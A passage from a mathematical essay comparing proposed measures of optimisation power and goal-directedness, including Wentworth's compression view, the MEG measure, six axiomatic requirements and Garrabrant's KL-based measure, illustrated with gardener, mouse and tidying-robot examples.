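where E[u] is the action's expected utility. The term log₂ Z is the same for every action. Maximising expected utility and minimising the average description length are therefore the same task, and the two scales differ only by a constant and a minus sign.

For the same reason, the equivalence doesn't provide a measure of optimisation. In the gardener example, doubling the utilities doesn't change her preferences, but it doubles the number of bits that watering saves.

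| | Utilities 0, 1, 2 | Utilities 0, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities of dying, surviving, thriving | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 1/21, 4/21, 16/21 |
| Average description length, left alone | 1.81 bits | 2.39 bits |
| Average description length, watering | 1.56 bits | 1.89 bits |
| Saved by watering | 0.25 bits | 0.50 bits |

Wentworth's derivation leaves the scale open. It multiplies the utilities by any positive number α before taking the softmax, so each utility function corresponds to a family of codes. But in the comments, he wrote that treating optimisation as compression gives a meaningful sense in which changes are "large" or "small", which utility alone doesn't give. He was answering a reader who described a world with 2¹⁰⁰ states, three quarters of which the reader likes equally (utility 1) and the rest of which they dislike equally (utility 0). Restricting the world to the liked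 states saves only 0.42 bits, and Wentworth thought this was right because such a large target is easy to hit.

The 0.42 bits come from counting states, as in Yudkowsky's measure, whereas the change in description length under the softmax code depends on α. If all the states are equally likely at first, reaching a liked state for certain raises expected utility from 0.75 to 1, which shortens the description by 0.25α bits. That is 0.25 bits if α is 1 and 25 bits if α is 100.

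The equivalence is more useful for describing what an optimiser does. Since cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence, an optimiser can improve its result by making the outcome more predictable or by bringing its distribution closer to q. When it can't change the entropy, only the KL divergence matters. All three of the gardener's actions have an entropy of 1.5 bits, so her best action is the one that brings the distribution over the plant's outcomes closest to q. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, leaving the plant alone is 0.31 bits away from q and watering is 0.06 bits away.

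When the entropy can change, q is no longer the ideal. A distribution equal to q would need 1.38 bits on average, whereas certain thriving needs only 0.81. Wentworth avoids this problem by adding variables to the description of the world until the entropy is the same for every choice. For example, if the choice is between tossing a coin and rolling a die, we can suppose that both always happen and that the choice determines which result counts.

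Z can be infinite when the outcome space is infinite. For example, if utility rises with the number of paperclips and that number has no limit, Z and every code length are infinite. Asked about this case, Wentworth replied that the differences between code lengths can still be finite, so one can compare outcomes without computing Z.

Wentworth suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already had the idea, and MacDermott confirmed it in a comment. In Friston's theory of active inference, agents act and perceive to reduce the mismatch between their predictions and their sensations. The quantity they minimise includes the same cross-entropy as one of its terms, and Friston often builds the preferred distribution by taking the softmax of a utility function.

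### Fitting the scale to behaviour

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that the scale of the utilities might not be arbitrary, because real systems probably don't always pick the best action. If they choose by something like a softmax, better actions are only more likely, and the scale determines how strongly a system responds to a given difference in utility. The respondent agreed that this might be so, but asked where the scale parameter would come from.

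In a later paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (NeurIPS 2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues answer this by estimating the parameter from behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does.

To get predictions from a goal, they consider each level of expected utility that the system could achieve, and take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This allows for imperfect systems and assumes nothing about them beyond their level of success. For a single choice among n actions in a situation s, the resulting behaviour is a softmax:

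π_β(d | s) is proportional to e^(β × expected utility of d in s)

With β = 0 the system acts at random, with a large β it nearly always takes the best action, and with a negative β it tends towards the worst. MEG uses the β that best predicts the system's real behaviour, and compares its predictions with random guessing:

MEG = max over β of E[ log₂ π_β(d | s) − log₂ (1/n) ]

The average is over what the system actually does. When the system makes several decisions, their terms add up, and the predictions for early decisions account for later ones.

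The paper's example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and it reaches the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, because the softmax then also gives an 80% chance of reaching the cheese. The score is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats (the natural-logarithm units the paper uses). A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 1 bit, or 0.69 nats.

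Fitting β removes the arbitrary unit. If we set β = 1, the softmax predicts the right move with probability 88%, and doubling the utilities raises this to 98%. A mouse that always finds the cheese would then seem more strongly goal-directed under the doubled utilities, although they represent the same goal. If we fit β instead, doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the predictions unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG stays the same if we add any constant to the utilities or multiply them by any nonzero number.

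That includes negative numbers, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for the goal of getting the cheese. In a footnote, the paper corrects this by making the score negative when a system does worse than random choice. With this correction, MEG passes the test that the worst-outcome formula failed. Suppose an agent chooses directly among three outcomes and always takes the second best. It scores +0.33 bits if the utilities are 0, 9 and 10, zero if they are 0, 5 and 10, and −0.33 bits if they are 0, 1 and 10. Without the correction, it scores 0.33 bits in both the first and last cases.

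MEG compares a system's behaviour with random behaviour by the same system, while the measures of optimisation power compare outcomes with a default. A system can therefore have a high MEG while barely changing the outcome. Suppose the gardener has only two options, and watering raises the plant's chance of thriving by one in a million. If she always waters it, she gets the maximum of 1 bit. MacDermott's tidying robot shows the opposite case. If the room ends up tidy whatever the robot's program chooses, the robot's MEG for tidiness is zero, but the tidy room scores 11 bits of optimisation power when the default is a room without a robot.

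"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The paper makes the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and scores an optimal policy for each goal size. It also uses a small neural network to search for the utility function that best explains the agent's movements.

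| Goal squares | MEG for the actual reward (nats) | MEG for the best utility function found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward fell by about half as the number of goal squares rose from one to four, though it rose slightly at the last step. According to the paper, it fell because success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies do well. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts this well. The search gives only a lower bound. With a single goal square, it evidently missed a better explanation, since the actual reward scores higher than anything it found.

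The result also depends on what the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. According to the paper, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore reveal little. Nearly identical policies can also score very differently if an early choice takes them into different parts of the environment.

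*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests language models with a different definition. It compares a model's performance with what the model could achieve by making full use of its abilities, so that 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random. If the task is to build the tallest tower from a set of blocks, a model that is bad at measuring blocks can score 1 without building the tallest one. This separates effort from ability, whereas MEG can give the same score to an agent that lacks ability and one that doesn't try hard. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) rejects the search for an objective measure and proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents.

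*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests agents on grids. It measures the share of an agent's moves that are optimal and how far its choices diverge from those of an optimal policy. Larger grids and more obstacles lowered the share and increased the divergence. But the share of optimal moves counts a slight detour and a disastrous turn as equal errors, so, like a ranking, it does not reflect the size of utility differences.

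## Six requirements for a measure, and what they rule out

In their sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel start from requirements instead of formulas. They score an action directly by a function OP(p, p_a, u) of the default distribution, the achieved distribution and the utility function, and they allow infinite scores. The number of outcomes is finite. Six requirements must hold for every choice of p, p_a, p_b and u:

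| Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Continuity: small changes in the inputs never make the score jump | OP is continuous in p, p_a and u |
| Invariance under positive scaling | OP(p, p_a, αu) = OP(p, p_a, u) for α > 0 |
| Invariance under translation | OP(p, p_a, u + β) = OP(p, p_a, u) |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | OP(p, p_a, u) = 0 if E_pa[u] = E_p[u] |
| Strict monotonicity: more expected utility, higher score | OP(p, p_a, u) > OP(p, p_b, u) if E_pa[u] > E_pb[u] |
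| Convex-linearity | OP(p, λp_a + (1−λ)p_b, u) = λOP(p, p_a, u) + (1−λ)OP(p, p_b, u) for λ from 0 to 1 |

Here E_pa[u] is the expected utility of the action and E_p[u] that of the default. Together, the zero requirement and strict monotonicity make the score positive for gains and negative for losses. This distinguishes the two versions of the gardener example that motivated the project. In both, the gardener makes sure that her plant survives. When the utilities are 0, 9 and 10, she gains, because the default averages 7. When they are 0, 1 and 10, she loses, because the default averages 3.

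Convex-linearity comes from the analogy with entropy. It holds exactly when an action's score is the average of scores for its possible outcomes.

The seventh, informal requirement is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". A measure is weird if a terrible outcome can distort it even when that outcome is impossible. An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, and it shouldn't just reproduce expected utility.

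### What the six leave over

According to the sequel's Proposition 1, giving back expected utility is more or less all that the six allow. The proof is short. Let f(x) be the score for making outcome x certain. Every achieved distribution is a mixture of such certainties, so by convex-linearity an action's score is the average of f over its outcomes. By strict monotonicity, this average ranks actions as expected utility does. So f is itself a utility function for the same preferences, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that f must equal αu + β with α > 0. Finally, the default has to score zero, which fixes β. Writing c for 1/α, we get

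OP(p, p_a, u) = (E_pa[u] − E_p[u]) / c

The six requirements leave only the unit c to choose. It may depend on the default and the utilities but not on the action, and it must double when the utilities double. So for a given default and given preferences, all measures that meet the requirements differ only in their unit, and each makes the gain from watering four times the loss from weedkiller. The choice of unit matters only when we compare one problem with another.

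"Towards Measures of Optimisation" gives the example of dividing by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, and remarks that the result isn't very interesting. It also doesn't quite work, because the difference can be negative. Suppose we divide by the utility of the plant thriving minus the utility of it dying. This difference is negative for a neighbour who wants the plant dead, so weedkiller gets a negative score even though it raises the neighbour's expected utility.

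The six requirements contradict each other because the sequel allows every utility function, including the constant ones of people who don't care what happens. Suppose watering scores s for the gardener. If we repeatedly halve all her utilities, they shrink towards zero, but scaling invariance keeps the score at s. By continuity, watering must still score s when every utility is exactly zero. Watering then leaves expected utility unchanged, so it must score 0. Hence s = 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity, because that requires watering to score more than the default. Proposition 1 is therefore only vacuously true, since nothing satisfies either side of it. Dropping convex-linearity doesn't remove the contradiction, because the argument doesn't use it.

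The repair is to exclude constant utility functions. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, do something similar in one of their models, where they represent each nonconstant utility function by the version that runs from 0 to 1. We can then use the range of the utilities as the unit:

OP = (E_pa[u] − E_p[u]) / (max u − min u)

This measure meets all six requirements. Watering scores 0.2 and weedkiller −0.05 on either of the gardener's scales. But the measure is weird in the sense that "Towards Measures of Optimisation" sets out to avoid. Including an impossible meteorite worth −1,000 makes the range grow from 1 to 1,001 and lowers watering's score to 0.0002.

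A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested giving up bits and proposed two other units: the standard deviation of utility under the default, and the largest possible gain, max u − E_p[u]. Both meet the six requirements as long as every outcome has nonzero probability under the default. Watering scores 0.52 in standard deviations and 0.31 as a share of the largest possible gain.

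The standard deviation is the more promising of the two. If an action guarantees a success that had default probability q, the score is √((1−q)/q), which is 1.7 when q is 1/4 and 45 for MacDermott's tidying robot, where q is 1/2048. So a measure can meet all six requirements and still reflect how unlikely the result was. The sequel leaves room for this, noting that a subtler choice of unit might be interesting. However, very bad outcomes still have a large effect even when they are improbable. If the meteorite has a chance of one in a million, with or without watering, the score for watering drops from 0.52 to 0.19.

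### How the earlier measures do

With constant utility functions excluded, the earlier proposals compare as follows.

| Requirement | Yudkowsky | Worst-outcome formula | Altair, adapted to actions | Gain divided by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | No | No | Not if the default averages 0 | Yes |
| Scaling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zero for no change | No | No | Yes | Yes |
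| Strict monotonicity | No | No | Not if the default averages 0 | Yes |
| Convex-linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky's measure fails strict monotonicity. In the sequel's counterexample, there are three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle one for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. Even odds of the best and the worst have an expected utility of only 2 but score 0.79 bits. The worst-outcome formula also fails on this example, because it gives the certain 3 zero bits and the gamble 0.40.

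Both measures fail continuity because of ties. On Yudkowsky's measure, thriving scores 2 bits if survival is worth even slightly less than thriving, but 0.42 bits if the two are worth the same.

The sequel states that Altair's measure meets every requirement except translation invariance, and leaves the proof to the reader. This can't be proved when the default's expected utility is zero, because Altair's formula divides by that number and gives small and large gains the same score of infinity.

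### Garrabrant's measure

Scott Garrabrant's suggestion gives up convex-linearity. It starts from a measure of disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of anyone's goals, and credits the action with the least disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use KL divergence for the disturbance:

OP⁺(p, p_a, u) = min D(p ‖ p′), over every p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_pa[u]

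Watering the plant moves the distribution of outcomes 0.25 bits from the default. A distribution only 0.16 bits from the default would give the same expected utility, 0.55, with a 16% chance that the plant dies, 36% that it survives and 48% that it thrives. Watering therefore scores 0.16, because the rest of the change wasn't needed to reach 0.55. The formula depends on the action only through its expected utility, so any two actions that achieve 0.55 get the same score.

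Statisticians already use this quantity and call it KL_inf. Shekhar and Agrawal (2026), in *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints*, describe what it means for outcomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose someone claims that untended plants average a utility of 0.55, when their utilities actually follow the gardener's default. We inspect untended plants one at a time until we can reject the claim, using a test that would reject a true claim at most one time in a thousand. Any such test needs an average of at least log₂(1000)/KL_inf plants, which is about 62 here. Garrabrant's score is therefore the fastest rate at which observations of the default can refute the claim that outcomes average this well without the gardener. This gives the bits an operational meaning, which most of the other proposals lack.

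Shekhar and Agrawal also give a formula that makes the score easy to compute. With m for the expected utility to be matched, it is the largest value of

E_p[ log₂(1 − λ(u − m)) ]

over all numbers λ that keep the bracket from going negative. Instead of searching through distributions, one searches for a single number. For watering it is about 1.06.

The measure behaves oddly near certainty. If an action guarantees the best outcome, only a distribution that also guarantees that outcome does as well, and D(p ‖ p′) is then infinite unless the default guaranteed it too. In terms of the test, one untidy room is enough to refute the hypothesis that rooms are always tidy. Swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence removes the infinity. The smallest D(p′ ‖ p) among distributions that guarantee the best outcome is −log₂ of that outcome's default probability, which is the value Yudkowsky's measure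 gives.

The choice matters a good deal when MacDermott's tidying robot is unreliable.

| The robot tidies the room | Yudkowsky | Garrabrant | Garrabrant, KL swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 5.5 bits | 0.99 bits | 4.5 bits |
| Nine times in ten | 9.9 bits | 3.3 bits | 9.4 bits |
| Always | 11 bits | Infinite | 11 bits |

When success is rare by default, Garrabrant's score is close to −log₂ of the chance of failure, so it depends mostly on the robot's reliability and hardly at all on how unlikely a tidy room was. If the default chance were one in a million instead of 1/2048, the score of the robot that works half the time would rise only from 0.99 to 1.00 bits, while its score under the swapped version would rise from 4.5 to 9.0. Anyone who liked Yudkowsky's measure because it reflects how small a target was hit will probably prefer the swapped version.

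MacDermott and colleagues later proposed a very similar measure of goal-directedness. When the gain comes from a single choice in a known situation, their measure is the swapped version with a uniform default over actions. Both formulas give 0.28 bits for their example of a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time.

The sequel calls Garrabrant's measure "not obviously weird", but an impossible outcome can distort its scores too, if the outcome is good enough. Suppose a bloom worth 1,000 has no chance of appearing whatever the gardener does. Shifting 0.02% of the default probability to it would raise expected utility as much as watering does, so the score for watering falls from 0.16 bits to 0.0003. The swapped version ignores outcomes that the default rules out, because moving probability to them would take infinitely many bits. But if the bloom has a default chance of one in a billion,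 that version's score for watering also falls, to about 0.003 bits.

### Losses

So far an action that lowers expected utility scores zero. To give it a negative score, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel subtract the least disturbance that would bring the action's result back up to the default's level:

OP⁻(p, p_a, u) = min D(p_a ‖ p′), over every p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_p[u]

According to Proposition 2, the combined measure, OP⁺ − OP⁻, meets every requirement except convex-linearity. This is nearly right for gains. The paper's proof of strict monotonicity needs two outcomes that both become more likely, which is impossible when there are only two, but the proof is easy to replace. Mixing a little of the default into the distribution that achieves a gain with the least KL divergence lowers that divergence and reduces expected utility only slightly, so a slightly smaller gain always requires less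 divergence.

Continuity also mostly holds. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018), a paper on learning which of several gambles pays best, includes a bound on how fast KL_inf can grow. With utilities between 0 and 1, raising the target by ε to a new level μ adds at most ε/(1−μ) in natural-log units. The bound becomes useless as μ approaches 1, where the score can jump. Guaranteeing the best outcome scores zero if the default already guarantees it, but infinity if the default falls short of certainty by any amount. We can avoid this by requiring every outcome to have nonzero default probability.

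Strict monotonicity fails for losses. Take utilities of 0, 40 and 100 with default probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, which average 50. One action gives 40 for certain. The smallest change that restores an average of 50 keeps 5/6 of the probability on 40 and moves 1/6 to 100, a change of log₂(6/5), or 0.26 bits. Another action is a gamble with a 61% chance of 0 and a 39% chance of 100, averaging 39. Adjusting its odds to 50/50 restores the average with a change of only 0.04 bits. So the gamble scores −0.04 and the certain 40 scores −0.26, although the gamble has the lower expected utility.

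Measuring the disturbance from the achieved distribution is a mistake, because it makes the score depend on how the action's probabilities are spread out as well as on its expected utility. The proof in the sequel covers only gains and wrongly treats losses as similar.

A footnote in the sequel contains the repair, though its authors offer it for another purpose. They distinguish accidental damage, which OP⁻ is meant to measure, from deliberately making things worse. For deliberate harm they suggest the least disturbance of the default that does at least as badly:

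min D(p ‖ p′), over every p′ with E_p′[u] ≤ E_pa[u]

This is the formula for gains turned upside down, so it depends on the action only through expected utility. In the example, the certain 40 now scores −0.06 and the gamble −0.07, which is the right order. The measure meets the first five requirements if it uses this version of losses and excludes constant utility functions and default probabilities of zero. The drawbacks are that an accident gets the same score as sabotage with the same expected utility, and that guaranteeing the worst outcome scores minus infinity.

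### Difficulty, desirability and the authors' doubts

A commenter on the sequel questioned the zero requirement and strict monotonicity. Suppose someone who wants to maximise expected income can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The commenter asked why the robbery should need less optimisation power.

One reply accepted that optimisation power could reasonably mean how difficult a result is to achieve, regardless of how desirable it is. But perhaps we only want to credit useful optimisation. A robbery isn't very impressive, however hard it was, if the robber neither enjoys it nor makes much money from it. The reply added that a desirable result is some evidence of a wide range of options, whereas a difficult one isn't, since people don't generally try to do things because they are difficult.

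Garrabrant's measure is the smallest shift in the default distribution that would yield as much money as the robbery did, by any route. It ignores how far the robbery itself shifted the distribution. A measure of difficulty might keep that whole disturbance, D(p ‖ p_a), but this quantity couldn't distinguish watering from weedkiller. The objection seems to me to show that the word "optimisation" covers two quantities, more than it shows a flaw in the requirements.

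Similarly, when asked in another exchange which requirements could be dropped, one author said the two invariances should stay, but the zero requirement and strict monotonicity could probably be dropped if somebody had an argument about what optimisation power is meant to measure.

"Towards Measures of Optimisation" also mentions replacing convex-linearity with convexity, but doesn't investigate it. Under convexity, a mixture may score less than the average of its parts but never more. Garrabrant's measure already meets this weaker condition for gains.

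MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel end with three doubts about the project. Utility functions may already be the right concept, since they measure optimisation directly, while probabilities don't directly measure information. Or the right concept may need only a preference ordering and have nothing to do with utility, as Altair holds. The two writers also worry that copying information theory puts form over substance, and suggest that a good definition comes from working on a clear practical problem that shows when the definition is wrong.

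### Sequences of events

"Towards Measures of Optimisation" describes studying several optimisation events, instead of one, as the most interesting direction. Information adds up over independent messages, so it seems natural to ask whether optimisation adds up over independent events. Its authors said they hadn't thought much about how to formulate this.

If the joint utility of two independent problems is the sum of their utilities, the new requirement is incompatible with the other six. Those six make every score a gain divided by a unit. When only one problem improves, the joint score must equal that problem's own score, so the joint unit must equal that problem's unit. The same holds for the other problem, so all problems must share one unit. But doubling one problem's utilities must double its unit, so the units can't all be the same.

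Garrabrant's measure isn't additive in this sense either. Suppose a process makes one fair coin always land heads and another land heads 80% of the time, and utility is the number of heads. With the KL swapped, the coins score 1 and 0.28 bits separately but only 1.06 bits together, because making each coin land heads 90% of the time would also give 1.8 heads on average, with a smaller KL divergence. In the original version, the certain coin alone scores infinity, while the pair scores less than 1.5 bits. The goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues adds up terms for successive decisions, but it must fit one value of β to all of them, so it also gives 1.06 bits for the pair.

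A footnote in the sequel suggests a different rule for successive changes to the same situation, that moving from p₁ to p₂ and then to p₃ should score as much as moving directly from p₁ to p₃. This is compatible with the six requirements if the unit doesn't depend on the default, as when we divide by the range. Under this rule and the six requirements, equal scores mean equal gains in expected utility, so a constant score means linear growth. The authors had guessed that additivity would instead lead to Altair's condition that a constant score means exponential growth.

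Nobody seems to have taken up the suggestion directly. LessWrong's article *Optimization*, last edited in May 2026, still presents Yudkowsky's measure, and none of the posts from 2024 to 2026 listed under it has a title about scoring sequences. The closest relatives answer other questions:

- *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a post of December 2025, counts optimisation as the fall in entropy over one step. It explains a theorem of Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd: any reduction beyond the most that a policy could achieve without observing its environment takes at least one bit of information about the environment per bit. Preferences play no part, so certain death and certain thriving would count equally for the gardener's plant.
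- Cross and colleagues give axioms for an "optimizing power" k. At k = 0 the default stays as it was, expected utility never falls as k rises, and in the limit all the probability gathers near the best outcomes. The axioms don't fix a unit, since replacing k with 2k satisfies them equally well.
- *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) does require additivity, in bits, but for a person's power to attain many possible goals. The power in two situations that don't interact must be the sum of the power in each, where a joint goal means attaining a goal in both. Its basic quantity is how well the person can attain each goal, on a natural scale from 0 to 1, so it avoids the arbitrary units of utility.
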